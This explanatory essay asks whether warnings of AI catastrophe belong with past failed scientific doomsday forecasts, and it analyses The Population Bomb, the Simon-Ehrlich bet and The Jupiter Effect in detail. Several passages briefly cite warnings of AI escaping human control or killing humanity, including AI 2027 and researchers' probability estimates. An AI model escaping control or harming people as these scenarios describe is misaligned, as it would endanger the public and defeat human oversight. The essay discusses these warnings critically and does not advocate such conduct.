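# Failed doomsday forecasts by scientists, and whether warnings of AI catastrophe belong with them

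## What is the argument from failed doomsday forecasts?

Since the 1960s, a number of scientists have told the public in books, articles and television interviews that a catastrophe was close, and some of the most famous of these catastrophes never came. The argument from failed doomsday forecasts, in its simplest form, is that people with scientific credentials have often publicly forecast catastrophes that did not happen, so a new warning of the same kind deserves little belief. In 2026 the new warning is usually about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think AI systems could cause human extinction, mass death or a lasting loss of human control (AI catastrophe, for short), and critics answer that the public has heard such warnings before.

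Two books are the standard examples. One is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. It sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation. Ehrlich was a Stanford University biologist who worked mainly on butterflies, birds and plants, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

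John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, astronomers with doctorates from Cambridge, forecast in *The Jupiter Effect* (1974) that a rare alignment of the planets would trigger a great earthquake in California around 1982.

All three men were credentialed authors, meaning writers with a research degree or a scientific post in any field. All three also made out-of-field forecasts, meaning forecasts on subjects outside their own research training. Ehrlich, an insect specialist, forecast famine, and two astronomers forecast an earthquake. Ehrlich shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in disciplines that have no Nobel prize, and Nature's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) credits him with founding the study of co-evolution, but he was not trained to estimate how much grain India could grow.

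Several writers compared warnings about AI with these books in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). Three days later the editorial board of Issues & Insights, an American opinion site, replied with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). They printed a version of Coxon's warning above two older ones, from the climate activist Greta Thunberg in 2018 and from Ehrlich in 1970, and wrote that they would be concerned "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" from experts already. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) also made the comparison, as did the computer scientist Ben Recht, who traced a line from Ehrlich to the AI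 forecasters in his blog post *The Doom Franchise* (2026).

A more careful version of the argument had come out in April, in Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He grants that each forecast has its own reasoning and that readers should judge it on its technical merits. But he thinks Western publics have had an appetite since the First World War for stories in which technology destroys civilization, so the popularity of such a story is poor evidence for it, and so are the prestigious names attached to it. He wants readers to withhold belief until somebody supplies a complete argument that justifies every step. This is a much weaker conclusion than that of the Issues & Insights editors, who treat the record of failed forecasts as a reason to stop listening. A person could accept Landau-Taylor's higher standard of proof and still end up alarmed about AI.

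### Reference class and base rate

Both versions of the argument use a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the group of past cases with which someone compares a new case to estimate its chances. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event occurred.

Suppose an office fire alarm has rung forty times, and one of those times there was a fire. If a worker who hears it ring again takes all forty rings as her reference class, she gets a base rate of one in forty and may well keep working. But thirty-six of those rings were tests, always on a Tuesday morning. If today is Thursday, the better reference class is the four rings that were not tests, one of which meant a fire, so the base rate is one in four. Both rates come from the same history and differ only in which past rings she compares with today's.

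Base rates are most trustworthy when they come from counted cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with present-day estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. No comparable records exist for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and nobody can observe a set of planets to see how often it happens.

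Critics take past forecasts of catastrophe as their reference class and count how many of the catastrophes happened as forecast. If the class holds thirty forecasts and none came true, the base rate is zero in thirty, and a thirty-first forecast starts out looking very unlikely. The argument appeals to lay readers because they can use it without an opinion about neural networks. One weakness is that the base rate depends on the class chosen. An AI warning might belong to "all popular forecasts of technological doom since 1918", "forecasts by scientists working outside their field", "warnings from people who build the technology", or more than one of these, and there is no reason to expect their base rates to match.

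### Failed forecasts, scenarios and self-defeating forecasts

Counting also requires deciding what counts as a failed forecast. Catastrophes that scientists wrote about but that never came fall into three kinds, which deserve different treatment. An invented town with one reservoir can illustrate all three.

A **failed forecast** says that an event will happen by a stated time, and the event does not happen by then. For example, a hydrologist might write in 2015 that a town's reservoir will be dry by 2020. If the reservoir is full in 2020 and nobody has done anything to keep it from drying up, the hydrologist was wrong.

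A **scenario** is a description of what would follow from given assumptions, without a claim that it will happen. For example, the hydrologist might write that if every summer were as dry as the last one and the town's water use kept growing at its present pace, the reservoir would be empty in five years. If the rains then return, she has made no mistake, provided her arithmetic was correct, because she never claimed that the dry summers would continue.

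A **self-defeating forecast** is a warning that fails because people acted on it and prevented the harm. For example, a hydrologist forecasts that a reservoir will be dry by 2020. The council believes her, fixes the leaking mains and bans lawn sprinklers, and in 2020 the reservoir is half full. A visitor who compares her forecast with the water level would count it as wrong, even though the town has good reason to thank her for it.

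These kinds are easy to tell apart in principle, but authors and their defenders have a motive to move a case from the first kind to one of the others. Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who wrote the book together, later maintained that their predictions were illustrative, which would make them scenarios. They also maintained that warnings like theirs had led to preventive action, which would make the predictions self-defeating. An author can easily call a forecast a scenario after the event, so the test is what the author wrote at the time and whether a reader then would have taken it as a claim about the future. Showing that a forecast was self-defeating is harder, because it requires evidence that people acted because of the warning and that the harm would have come if they had not.

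Even the word "failed" is disputed. The tribute to Ehrlich that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in November 2026 put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, which annoyed the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. She credits Ehrlich with being specific. The quotation marks are hard to justify because he predicted a number of deaths in a particular decade, and that decade has ended.

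Few careful writers are as bold as that. Landau-Taylor observes in Palladium that the most scrupulous people in each wave of alarm speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody ever proves them wrong in public. Journalists and activists then repeat the story without the conditions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of how AI might escape human control, falls somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. After critics took its title for a date, it added a note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Those estimates commit it to more than a scenario would, but to much less than "in the 1970s" does.

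Many AI warnings are given as probabilities, which don't fit the three kinds well. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI would have ended normal life for most readers, by killing or enslaving them or through the surrounding damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If the year passes quietly, Shlegeris will not have made a failed forecast in the sense above, because he thought a quiet year four times as likely as a disastrous one. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against him. Checking such a forecaster takes many forecasts, enough to see whether the things he calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time, and no one can collect that many about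 human extinction.

### Which cases count

A list of wrong predictions can be made as long as anyone likes, so a fair test needs a rule for admission that is fixed before the counting starts. A case belongs on the list if it meets four conditions:

- a credentialed author made the forecast;
- the author addressed it to the public;
- it named a catastrophe definite enough for an outsider to check;
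- it gave a time, and that time has passed.

The first two conditions are there because the argument is about how far lay people should trust a scientist who warns them directly. *The Jupiter Effect* plainly reached lay people. The University of Alaska's research centre for earth science was receiving inquiries about the disasters due in 1982, according to a Geophysical Institute piece also titled *The Jupiter Effect*. The other two conditions make it possible to judge fairly whether a forecast failed. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, declared in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. The war came and bombers burned whole cities, but civilization survived. Baldwin was a politician, so his forecast doesn't qualify anyway, but it shows that "the end of civilization" is vague enough for both sides to claim they were right.

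The rule deliberately applies whether or not the catastrophe came. If the list included only failures, its base rate of correct forecasts would be zero by construction, and it would be no evidence about the next warning. A scientist who publicly forecast a disaster, gave a date and turned out to be right belongs on the list just as much as Ehrlich does.

The rule excludes some of the warnings that critics cite. Issues & Insights compares Coxon's warning with two older ones, by Ehrlich and Thunberg, and only Ehrlich's meets the rule. Thunberg was fifteen in 2018 and had no scientific post, and she set a five-year deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for the extinction that would follow. Issues & Insights also cites President Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. That remark fails the rule too, because Carter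 was a head of government and said only that this "could" happen.

Religious prophecies are also excluded, though they are the oldest and largest source of failed doomsday dates. One reason, given by Landau-Taylor, is that Christian millenarian movements expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, not machines to destroy it. The more important reason is that prophets appeal to revelation or scripture while scientists appeal to evidence and training, so the failure of prophecies doesn't show how often scientists' forecasts fail.

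Scientific forecasts and religious prophecy can mix. Hal Lindsey, a bestselling author of biblical prophecy, cited *The Jupiter Effect* in support of his own book about Armageddon. Gribbin recalls in BackStory's *Apocalyptic Folly* that Jehovah's Witnesses once came to his door to tell him about the end of the world as foretold in *The Jupiter Effect*. He told them he had written the book and that it was wrong. In such cases, the original forecast counts as a scientist's forecast, but the religious prediction drawn from it does not.

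Writers without qualifications are excluded for a similar reason. Anyone can publish a date for doomsday, and a thousand wrong dates from people no scientist endorsed would make the base rate of failure look very high without showing whether scientific credentials make a forecast more reliable. Excluding these groups takes many easy examples away from the critics, but it also means that nobody can dismiss the remaining failures as the work of cranks.

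### The two parts of the argument

The argument starts from the historical claim that credentialed authors have often forecast catastrophes to the public and that these have seldom or never come. The inference is that AI warnings are similar enough to those forecasts to be about as unlikely to come true.

Even if the historical claim about failed forecasts is false, AI warnings could be as doubtful as ever. The familiar examples may be familiar because they failed, and a fuller list might include scientists who warned the public in time and were right. Some of the supposed failures may have been scenarios rather than predictions, or warnings that people heeded. If so, the critics would lose this objection, but the case that AI is dangerous would still need its own evidence.

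The inference could also fail even if the history is as bad as the critics believe. The office worker's alarm really did ring thirty-nine times out of forty without a fire, but that figure still misleads her on a Thursday. The new forecasts may likewise differ from the old ones in a way that affects their accuracy. Landau-Taylor sees no such difference in the reasoning. He argues that in every wave, people leap from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon. Someone who disagrees might reply that many of the people now warning about AI work on the systems they fear. Old newspapers and death statistics can go a long way toward settling the historical claim, but they are much less help with the inference, which depends on whether a machine-learning researcher who is frightened by her own field's systems is in the same position as Ehrlich when he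 wrote about India's food supply.

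## What did The Population Bomb forecast, and what happened?

Critics of doomsday forecasts cite *The Population Bomb* more than any other book. They often quote things that are not in it or that Paul Ehrlich did not offer as predictions, though the predictions he did make were still bad. He and his wife Anne drafted the book in about three weeks from his lecture notes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, wanted it quickly because he hoped to influence the 1968 presidential election. Only Paul's name went on the cover because the publisher thought single-author books got more attention.

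### The argument for famine

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opens with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum, where Ehrlich came to feel the population explosion he had previously only understood. The crowding he saw was weak evidence of such an explosion. Delhi had about 2.8 million people in 1966 and Paris about 8 million, according to Smithsonian magazine, yet few visitors to Paris came home worried about births. Delhi's population grew by half in the next decade, but mostly because people moved there from other parts of India to look for work.

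The rest of the case starts from the arithmetic of compound growth. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand people in a year, its population grows by 2%. The extra people then have children, so the growth compounds like interest. A population growing at an annual rate r doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. For small rates, that is about 70 divided by the percentage, or roughly 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2% and 23 years at 3%. By Ehrlich's figures, humanity doubled roughly once every thousand years between 6000 BC and 1650. The next doubling took about 200 years and the one after that 80, and by 1968 the population was on course to double again in 37 years.

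The populations of poor countries were growing fastest. Ehrlich gave doubling times of 20 years for the Philippines, 24 for Kenya and 140 for the United Kingdom. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads and supply of doctors in that time just to keep its standard of living from falling. He correctly traced the growth mainly to falling death rates. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate was 22 per thousand in 1945. The next year the island began using DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and by 1954 the rate had fallen to 10.

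Migration aside, a population stops growing only if births fall or deaths rise. Ehrlich called these the "birth rate solution" and the "death rate solution", and his logic was sound. To show that growth could not go on forever, he extended the 1968 rate for 900 years and got about a hundred people on every square yard of the planet, oceans included. He himself called the assumption that this rate would continue absurd. The calculation shows that growth must stop eventually, but not when.

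Ehrlich based the date on his beliefs about births and food. He thought birth rates could not fall in time. About 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children, and India's growth rate had risen from about 1.3% to nearly 3% despite a birth control programme begun in 1951. In 1966, after two years of bad harvests, the world's population grew by some 70 million but food output did not grow, leaving about 2% less food per person. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year, and Ehrlich thought its large surpluses were now gone. He saw no other source of food, because most unfarmed land was too dry or too poor and nobody knew how to farm the open sea.

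The food claim is the weakest step, because two droughts and a partial recovery don't establish a permanent decline. Ehrlich relied heavily on 1965 and 1966, when, as he acknowledged, India had bad monsoons. He also reported that 1967 had been a fine growing year almost everywhere, and that food per person would probably rise by 5% or 6%, to just below its 1964 level.

### What Ehrlich predicted and what he only imagined

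The book's most famous forecast is in its prologue, where Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in spite of any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He accepted that more food could save many lives, but thought it would only delay the disaster. This is a clear forecast because it gives a number, a cause and a decade.

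The first page of The Population Bomb presented its forecast as certain, but Ehrlich was less sure later in the book. In the chapter on food, he admitted that the scale of the famines was difficult to guess, although he had no doubt that there would be some. A few pages later he wrote that if the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 might continue for another twenty years, and if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that people should plan accordingly.

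The book also has three scenarios. In one, the United States fights China in South-East Asia, five Chinese nuclear devices explode off the West Coast, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends with a general nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which Ehrlich offered as the cheerful one, as many as half a billion people starve before the rich countries organize a recovery. He called these "just possibilities, not predictions", so it is a misreading to list the 100 million dead Americans among his failed forecasts. But he added that they showed the kinds of disasters that "will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades", which means he did intend the famines as a prediction.

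An error in the cheerful scenario suggests that Ehrlich was working fast. He described half a billion deaths as a fifth of the world's population, nine pages after correctly describing 500 million people as one in seven.

The claim that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, often credited to Ehrlich, came from Raymond Ewell, in a November 1967 speech to an association of American chemical manufacturers. Ehrlich quoted it with approval and added that he had met nobody familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". He was answering Madan Kaul, an Indian diplomat who had publicly hoped it would be. Ehrlich dropped his sentence about self-sufficiency from the 1971 edition because India's harvests had suddenly improved. In later editions he also changed the forecast dates of the great famines from the 1970s to the 1970s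 and 1980s.

Ehrlich made his most extreme statements outside the book. In a 1969 magazine article quoted by Smithsonian, he wrote that most of the people who would die in "the greatest cataclysm in the history of man" were already alive. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", and explained that he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. The book's chapters were cautious and its prologue was certain, but the CBS forecast went further, setting a deadline of 1985 with no conditions.

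| Statement | Where it comes from | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Prologue of the 1968 book | Forecast |
| Massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest | Chapter on food, 1968 | Forecast that holds "if the pessimists are correct" |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | Raymond Ewell, 1967 speech | Another man's forecast, which Ehrlich endorsed |
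| 500 million may starve within ten or fifteen years | A letter by John Hendrickson, in the book's appendix | A correspondent's estimate |
| Half a billion people starve | Third scenario, 1968 | Scenario |
| More than 100 million Americans die | First scenario, 1968 | Scenario, and the cause is nuclear fallout |
| "The end will come" within 15 years | CBS News interview, 1970 | Forecast |

### *Famine 1975!*

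The American brothers William and Paul Paddock had already predicted a date for the famine in their 1967 book *Famine 1975!*, and Ehrlich borrowed its line that around 1958 "the stork passed the plow". William Paddock was a plant pathologist, so his training was much closer to the subject of crop failure than Ehrlich's, but his date was no more accurate.

The Paddocks thought the United States would be unable to feed every hungry country, and proposed choosing among them by triage, a method from military medicine. When doctors have more wounded than they can treat, they sort them into those who will die regardless, those who will live without help, and those whom prompt treatment can save, and treat only the last group. As Ehrlich retold the plan, Libya would get no American food because it could buy its own with oil money. West Pakistan would get food because it might become self-sufficient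 with temporary help. India would get none because it was probably too far behind to save.

Ehrlich wrote that there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of this strategy, and that *Famine 1975!* might be remembered as one of the most important books of the age. He suggested that aid might go to West Pakistan but not East Pakistan, and perhaps to only some parts of India.

Triage of food aid works only if forecasters can tell which countries are beyond saving, and population doubling times could not have predicted what happened in India or East Pakistan. India had hungry years in the 1970s, but the economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that the country, which had frequent famines under British rule, has had none since it became a democracy. East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971 and had a famine a few years later, after a war of independence and severe floods.

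### What happened

Famines struck Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. The British economist Stephen Devereux counted four to five million deaths from starvation in that decade, most of them due to war. Smithsonian magazine describes his count as widely accepted. The Population Bomb forecast "hundreds of millions" of deaths, which means at least 200 million, or at least forty times Devereux's count.

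Counts of famine deaths are uncertain, because starving people often die of an infection first, as Ehrlich himself noted, and because governments hide famines. But even crude statistics would have shown deaths on the scale he forecast. Two hundred million deaths over ten years is 20 million a year, or around five per thousand people in a world of about four billion. The world's yearly death rate was about 13 per thousand between 1965 and 1974, so it should have climbed towards 18. Instead it fell, to about 10 by the late 1980s. The forecast therefore also failed in the later editions, which allowed the famines until the end of the 1980s.

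Famine was worse around 1960 than in the 1970s. Between 1959 and 1961, it killed tens of millions of people in China, mainly because of Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a forced programme of collective farming and industrialization. When Ehrlich was writing, few outsiders grasped how bad it had been. Devereux's finding about war also suggests that famine has political causes, so studying governments and armies would have been a better way to forecast famines in 1968 than studying birth rates.

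Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth. The world's population doubled from roughly 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, taking 43 years rather than the 35 or so he expected. India added nearly as many people by 1980 as Ewell had said it would. But Ehrlich was wrong about food. The average person now eats about 24% more calories than in the 1960s, although there are more than twice as many people. According to UN figures in Smithsonian magazine, about one person in four was hungry when the book appeared, and about one in ten half a century later. Most of the extra food came from existing farmland. The average weight of grain harvested per hectare worldwide has roughly tripled since the early 1960s.

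Birth rates also fell. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports a drop from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008. It gives these as world figures, but they fit developing countries better, since the world average was already below five in the early 1970s. Indian women were having about 2.6 children each by 2008. According to the article, Ehrlich attributed the decline to government-sponsored education, especially for women, new jobs for women, easier access to contraceptives and the rising cost of a large family.

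Ehrlich also made forecasts in the book that few people remember. He wrote that if trends in population and water use continued, the United States would "quite literally be dying of thirst" in 1984. American water use levelled off around 1980. He also wrote that Lake Erie had died of pollution and that Lake Michigan would soon die too. Both lakes still have commercial fisheries.

### How much could he have seen in 1968?

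Historians call the rise in harvests the Green Revolution. Plant breeders, including the American agronomist Norman Borlaug in Mexico, had developed wheat with short, stiff stems. Ordinary wheat grows tall and topples over when heavily fertilized, but the short varieties stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. The new seeds need fertilizer and a dependable water supply, so farmers with irrigated land adopted them first. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

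Ehrlich devoted several pages to the new seeds and thought they had the best chance of anything under way of reducing the coming famines. He reported that they could at least double yields under proper growing conditions. He cited an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season and might plant twice that the next year. Brown hoped for an agricultural revolution in Asia, and Ehrlich wrote, "I hope he is right."

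Ehrlich also had sensible reasons to doubt the new grains. William Paddock had warned that India was switching its wheat to a few barely tested varieties and that an unfamiliar disease might wipe them out. Brown himself admitted that much land was unsuitable and that some farmers would go back to their old seed. Ehrlich concluded that nobody could yet judge the new grains' potential.

That conclusion was reasonable, but it contradicts the prologue. If nobody could yet say how much the new wheat would yield, nobody could say that hundreds of millions would starve in spite of it. Ehrlich should have forecast a wide range of possible outcomes, including a good decade, but he took the bad end of the range and called it inevitable. He did the same with an estimate by Louis Bean, a speaker at a conference on hunger, who thought India's grain production had reached its maximum at about 93 to 95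 million tons. Bean gave odds of two to one that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. Ehrlich quoted the odds but did not soften his forecast to allow for the one-in-three chance that Bean was wrong. India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71.

The fall in births was harder to see. The world's population growth rate peaked during the 1960s, but statistics arrive late, and the ones Ehrlich had showed growth speeding up. Just before publication, he added a note that the doubling time had shortened from 37 years to 35. He did know that birth rates had fallen in every country that industrialized, that Japan had halved its birth rate after the war, and that growth was slowing in Taiwan and South Korea. He attributed the slowdown in Taiwan and South Korea to industrialization and thought it "foolish in the extreme" to expect the same elsewhere in Asia,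 in Africa or in Latin America. A demographer might have agreed with him in 1968, but this was still a guess about how fast poor countries would change, and Ehrlich's training in the study of butterflies gave him no special insight into that.

Ehrlich dismissed that objection. He compared the population problem to a sinking ship whose passengers include a group of distinguished scientists. When one offers to help man the pumps, the others refuse because pumping is "outside our field of competence", and they appoint a committee. But working out when the ship will sink takes expertise, unlike manning a pump.

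### The Ehrlichs' defence

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* was even more important than in 1968, and suggested that the book's most serious flaw might have been too much optimism. They conceded that some predictions had been wrong. Their defence of the rest has several parts, which don't all fail in the same way.

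Ehrlich told Smithsonian magazine that he regarded the famine stories as scenarios, that people kept quoting them as predictions, and that he would leave them out if he could go back. This is a fair defence of the three scenarios, but the forecasts in the prologue and the CBS interview were unconditional.

The Ehrlichs also argued that warnings like theirs prompted people to act, which would make the book a self-defeating forecast. But population control can't have prevented the famine. Ehrlich wrote that even drastic measures "need decades to work", and he was right, because most of the people who would need feeding in the 1970s were already alive in 1968. He also thought the United States needed a sweeping programme, with a powerful federal department of population and environment, and put its chances at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The programme never came into being,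 and the famine still didn't come.

Better harvests did prevent hunger, but farmers in Asia were already planting the new seeds before the book went on sale in May 1968, and Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. Earlier warnings may deserve some credit for those harvests. Governments and foundations paid for crop research partly because they feared hunger, and writers such as William Vogt, whose *Road to Survival* (1948) Ehrlich read as a student, had helped to spread that fear. *The Population Bomb* came too late to share the credit, and its advice that Americans stop sending food to India cannot be credited with saving anyone there.

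The defence works better for pollution. In 1972 the United States passed a strict law on water pollution and agreed with Canada to clean up the Great Lakes, and Lake Erie recovered over the following years. Ehrlich was one of many people who had demanded such measures, so his warning about the lakes may have helped prevent what it forecast.

In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That is a terrible figure if the estimate is sound, but it does not match the "hundreds of millions" forecast in the prologue. It covers about forty years, so it comes to between five and seven and a half million deaths a year, or 50 to 75 million in a decade. Most of the dead would also be people, mainly young children, whom long undernourishment left too weak to survive an illness, rather than victims of the famines he forecast. Ehrlich had quoted an estimate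 that at least three and a half million people would die of starvation in 1968 alone, before those famines had begun. He forecast a catastrophe on top of this existing hunger, and his later estimate mixes the two.

The last part of the defence is that the timing was wrong and the catastrophe may still come. Ehrlich described the fall in hunger to Smithsonian magazine as a temporary reprieve and thought a rise in the death rate more likely than a voluntary fall in births. Nobody can refute this prediction because it has no date, but Ehrlich's advice depended on the date. He recommended triage because he believed India would be starving within a few years. If the famine was fifty or a hundred years off, plant breeders, teachers and family planning clinics had time to do their work, and cutting off food aid would have been needlessly cruel.

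Some of the book's undated claims have held up well. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was strengthening the greenhouse effect and that a change of a few degrees in either direction could be very serious, but that scientists couldn't yet predict the overall result. He was less cautious about grain, and much of what critics quote comes from those forecasts.

Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong. The book's final chapter borrows from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God was the safe bet, since a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. Ehrlich reasoned that if he was right, his programme would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". He was mistaken about the second case, because alarm about population also encouraged governments to sterilize people by force.

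Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford, some eight months before the tribute that annoyed Demsas.

### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich once accepted a test with fixed terms, though it was about metals. The economist Julian Simon thought resources would become cheaper as the population grew, because people were good at finding substitutes and new supplies. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows later described the public challenge he issued in 1980. Anyone who thought resources were running out could pick a resource and a future date. If the price had risen by then, Simon would pay, and if it had fallen, he would collect.

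Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjust for inflation, and settle the difference. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, since a price can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Simon had first proposed a stake of $10,000 but cut it to $1,000, saying he cared about the principle. Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, an article sympathetic to Simon, reports that Ehrlich's side complained about the reduction, which later saved them more than $5,000.

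In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall in the real price of the basket at 36%. The cheque was for 57.6% of the original $1,000 because of inflation. A 36% loss on $1,000 is $360 in 1980 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade, so that was worth about $570 in 1990. Before adjusting for inflation, the same basket of metal cost about $1,000 at both dates. Its real price fell because almost everything else became more expensive.

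*Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) reran Ehrlich and Simon's bet for every possible starting year, using US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2007, corrected for inflation. It assumed that somebody bought equal amounts of the metals by value each year and held them for ten years. Ehrlich's side won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. Over 25-year periods it won 59%. Simon's win, which his admirers treat as proof that resources don't run out, came in one of the fifteen worst decades for anyone who, like Ehrlich, expected prices to rise.

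Kiel and colleagues rightly concluded that Simon was lucky, but their percentages are less exact than they look. A bet that starts in 1950 and one that starts in 1951 share nine of their ten years, so the 98 bets provide only about ten decades' worth of independent evidence. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, who looked at ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of them, as well as a bet on the whole century. The winner depends heavily on the starting year. In a tally on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon wins eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s, four from the 1990s, and none from the 2000s, although the last group had not yet run for ten years.

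On this evidence the bet was close to a coin toss, so neither man could have learned much about the next decade by winning it in 1990. The economist Philip Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, goes further and calls both men unskilled. He argues that prices show how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left in the ground, so falling prices couldn't settle their argument. Nor could metal prices settle the 1968 forecast, which was about starvation. If the two men had bet in 1968 on the world's death rate, Simon would have won in every decade since.

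## Why did The Jupiter Effect forecast an earthquake for 1982?

John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann wrote *The Jupiter Effect* (1974) to warn Californians of "the imminence of a devastating earthquake about 1982". Their forecast is as easy to check as Ehrlich's because it named a place, a kind of disaster and a year. But Ehrlich extended trends in births and harvests, while Gribbin and Plagemann proposed a chain of physical causes from the planets to the San Andreas Fault, the long break in the Earth's crust where western California slides past the rest of the continent.

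Gribbin told BackStory that the idea began when he was 25 and an editor at the journal *Nature*. He read a paper in *Science* about how tiny changes in the length of the day might affect earthquakes, which remarked that of course nobody would suggest the Sun caused them. Gribbin thought the Sun might change the winds, which might change the Earth's spin and so trigger earthquakes. He published the suggestion in *Science* in 1971 and forgot about it. Then an American publisher told him that a "suitably sensational" book on the subject could make them all rich. Gribbin had never written a book but liked the idea, and he recruited his friend Plagemann. The publisher found their manuscript too sober and dropped out, so they took it elsewhere.

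The finished argument had six steps:

1. About every 179 years the planets gather on one side of the Sun, as they would in 1982.
2. Their gravity raises tides on the Sun, which produce extra sunspots (dark, strongly magnetic patches) and flares (sudden eruptions).
3. The Sun therefore throws more charged particles at the Earth.
4. The particles disturb the upper atmosphere and shift the winds.
5. The winds press on mountain ranges and slightly change the speed at which the Earth turns.
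6. The jolt sets off the San Andreas Fault, which was already strained almost to breaking.

The forecast depended on every step being right, so it was much less likely to be right than any single step. If each of the five steps after the gathering of the planets had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five were right would be 1 in 32. The year 1982 came entirely from the planets. Without them, Gribbin's 1971 idea implied only that earthquakes might be more common when the Sun was active, which happens about every 11 years.

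### The tide on the Sun

The book described an event in which "all the planets will be aligned on the same side of the Sun", and its cover showed them in a row. But the planets were due to be spread over an arc of more than 95 degrees, and the Geophysical Institute pointed out that even the four largest would never fit within 60 degrees.

A perfect row would hardly have mattered either. A planet pulls on the whole Sun, but that moves the Sun without changing its shape. It raises a tide only because it pulls harder on the near side of the Sun than on the centre. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, and the difference in pull between two nearby points weakens with the cube:

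tide ≈ 2GMR / d³

M is the planet's mass, d its distance from the Sun, R the Sun's radius and G the gravitational constant. Only M and d differ between planets, so M/d³ is enough to compare their tides. Space Academy's *Do the Planets Control the Sun?* gives the results, rounded here, with the Earth's tide set to 1.

| Planet | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Tide on the Sun (Earth = 1) |
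|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.055 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Venus | 0.82 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Jupiter | 318 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Saturn | 95 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 19 | 0.002 |
| Neptune | 17 | 30 | 0.0006 |

Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, but it is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, and tides weaken with the cube of distance. Since 5.2 cubed is about 141, Jupiter's tide on the Sun is only 318/141, or about 2.3 times the Earth's. Venus raises nearly as large a tide because it is close to the Sun. The tides in the last column add up to about 6.5 times the Earth's, and Jupiter, Venus, the Earth and Mercury supply 98% of that.

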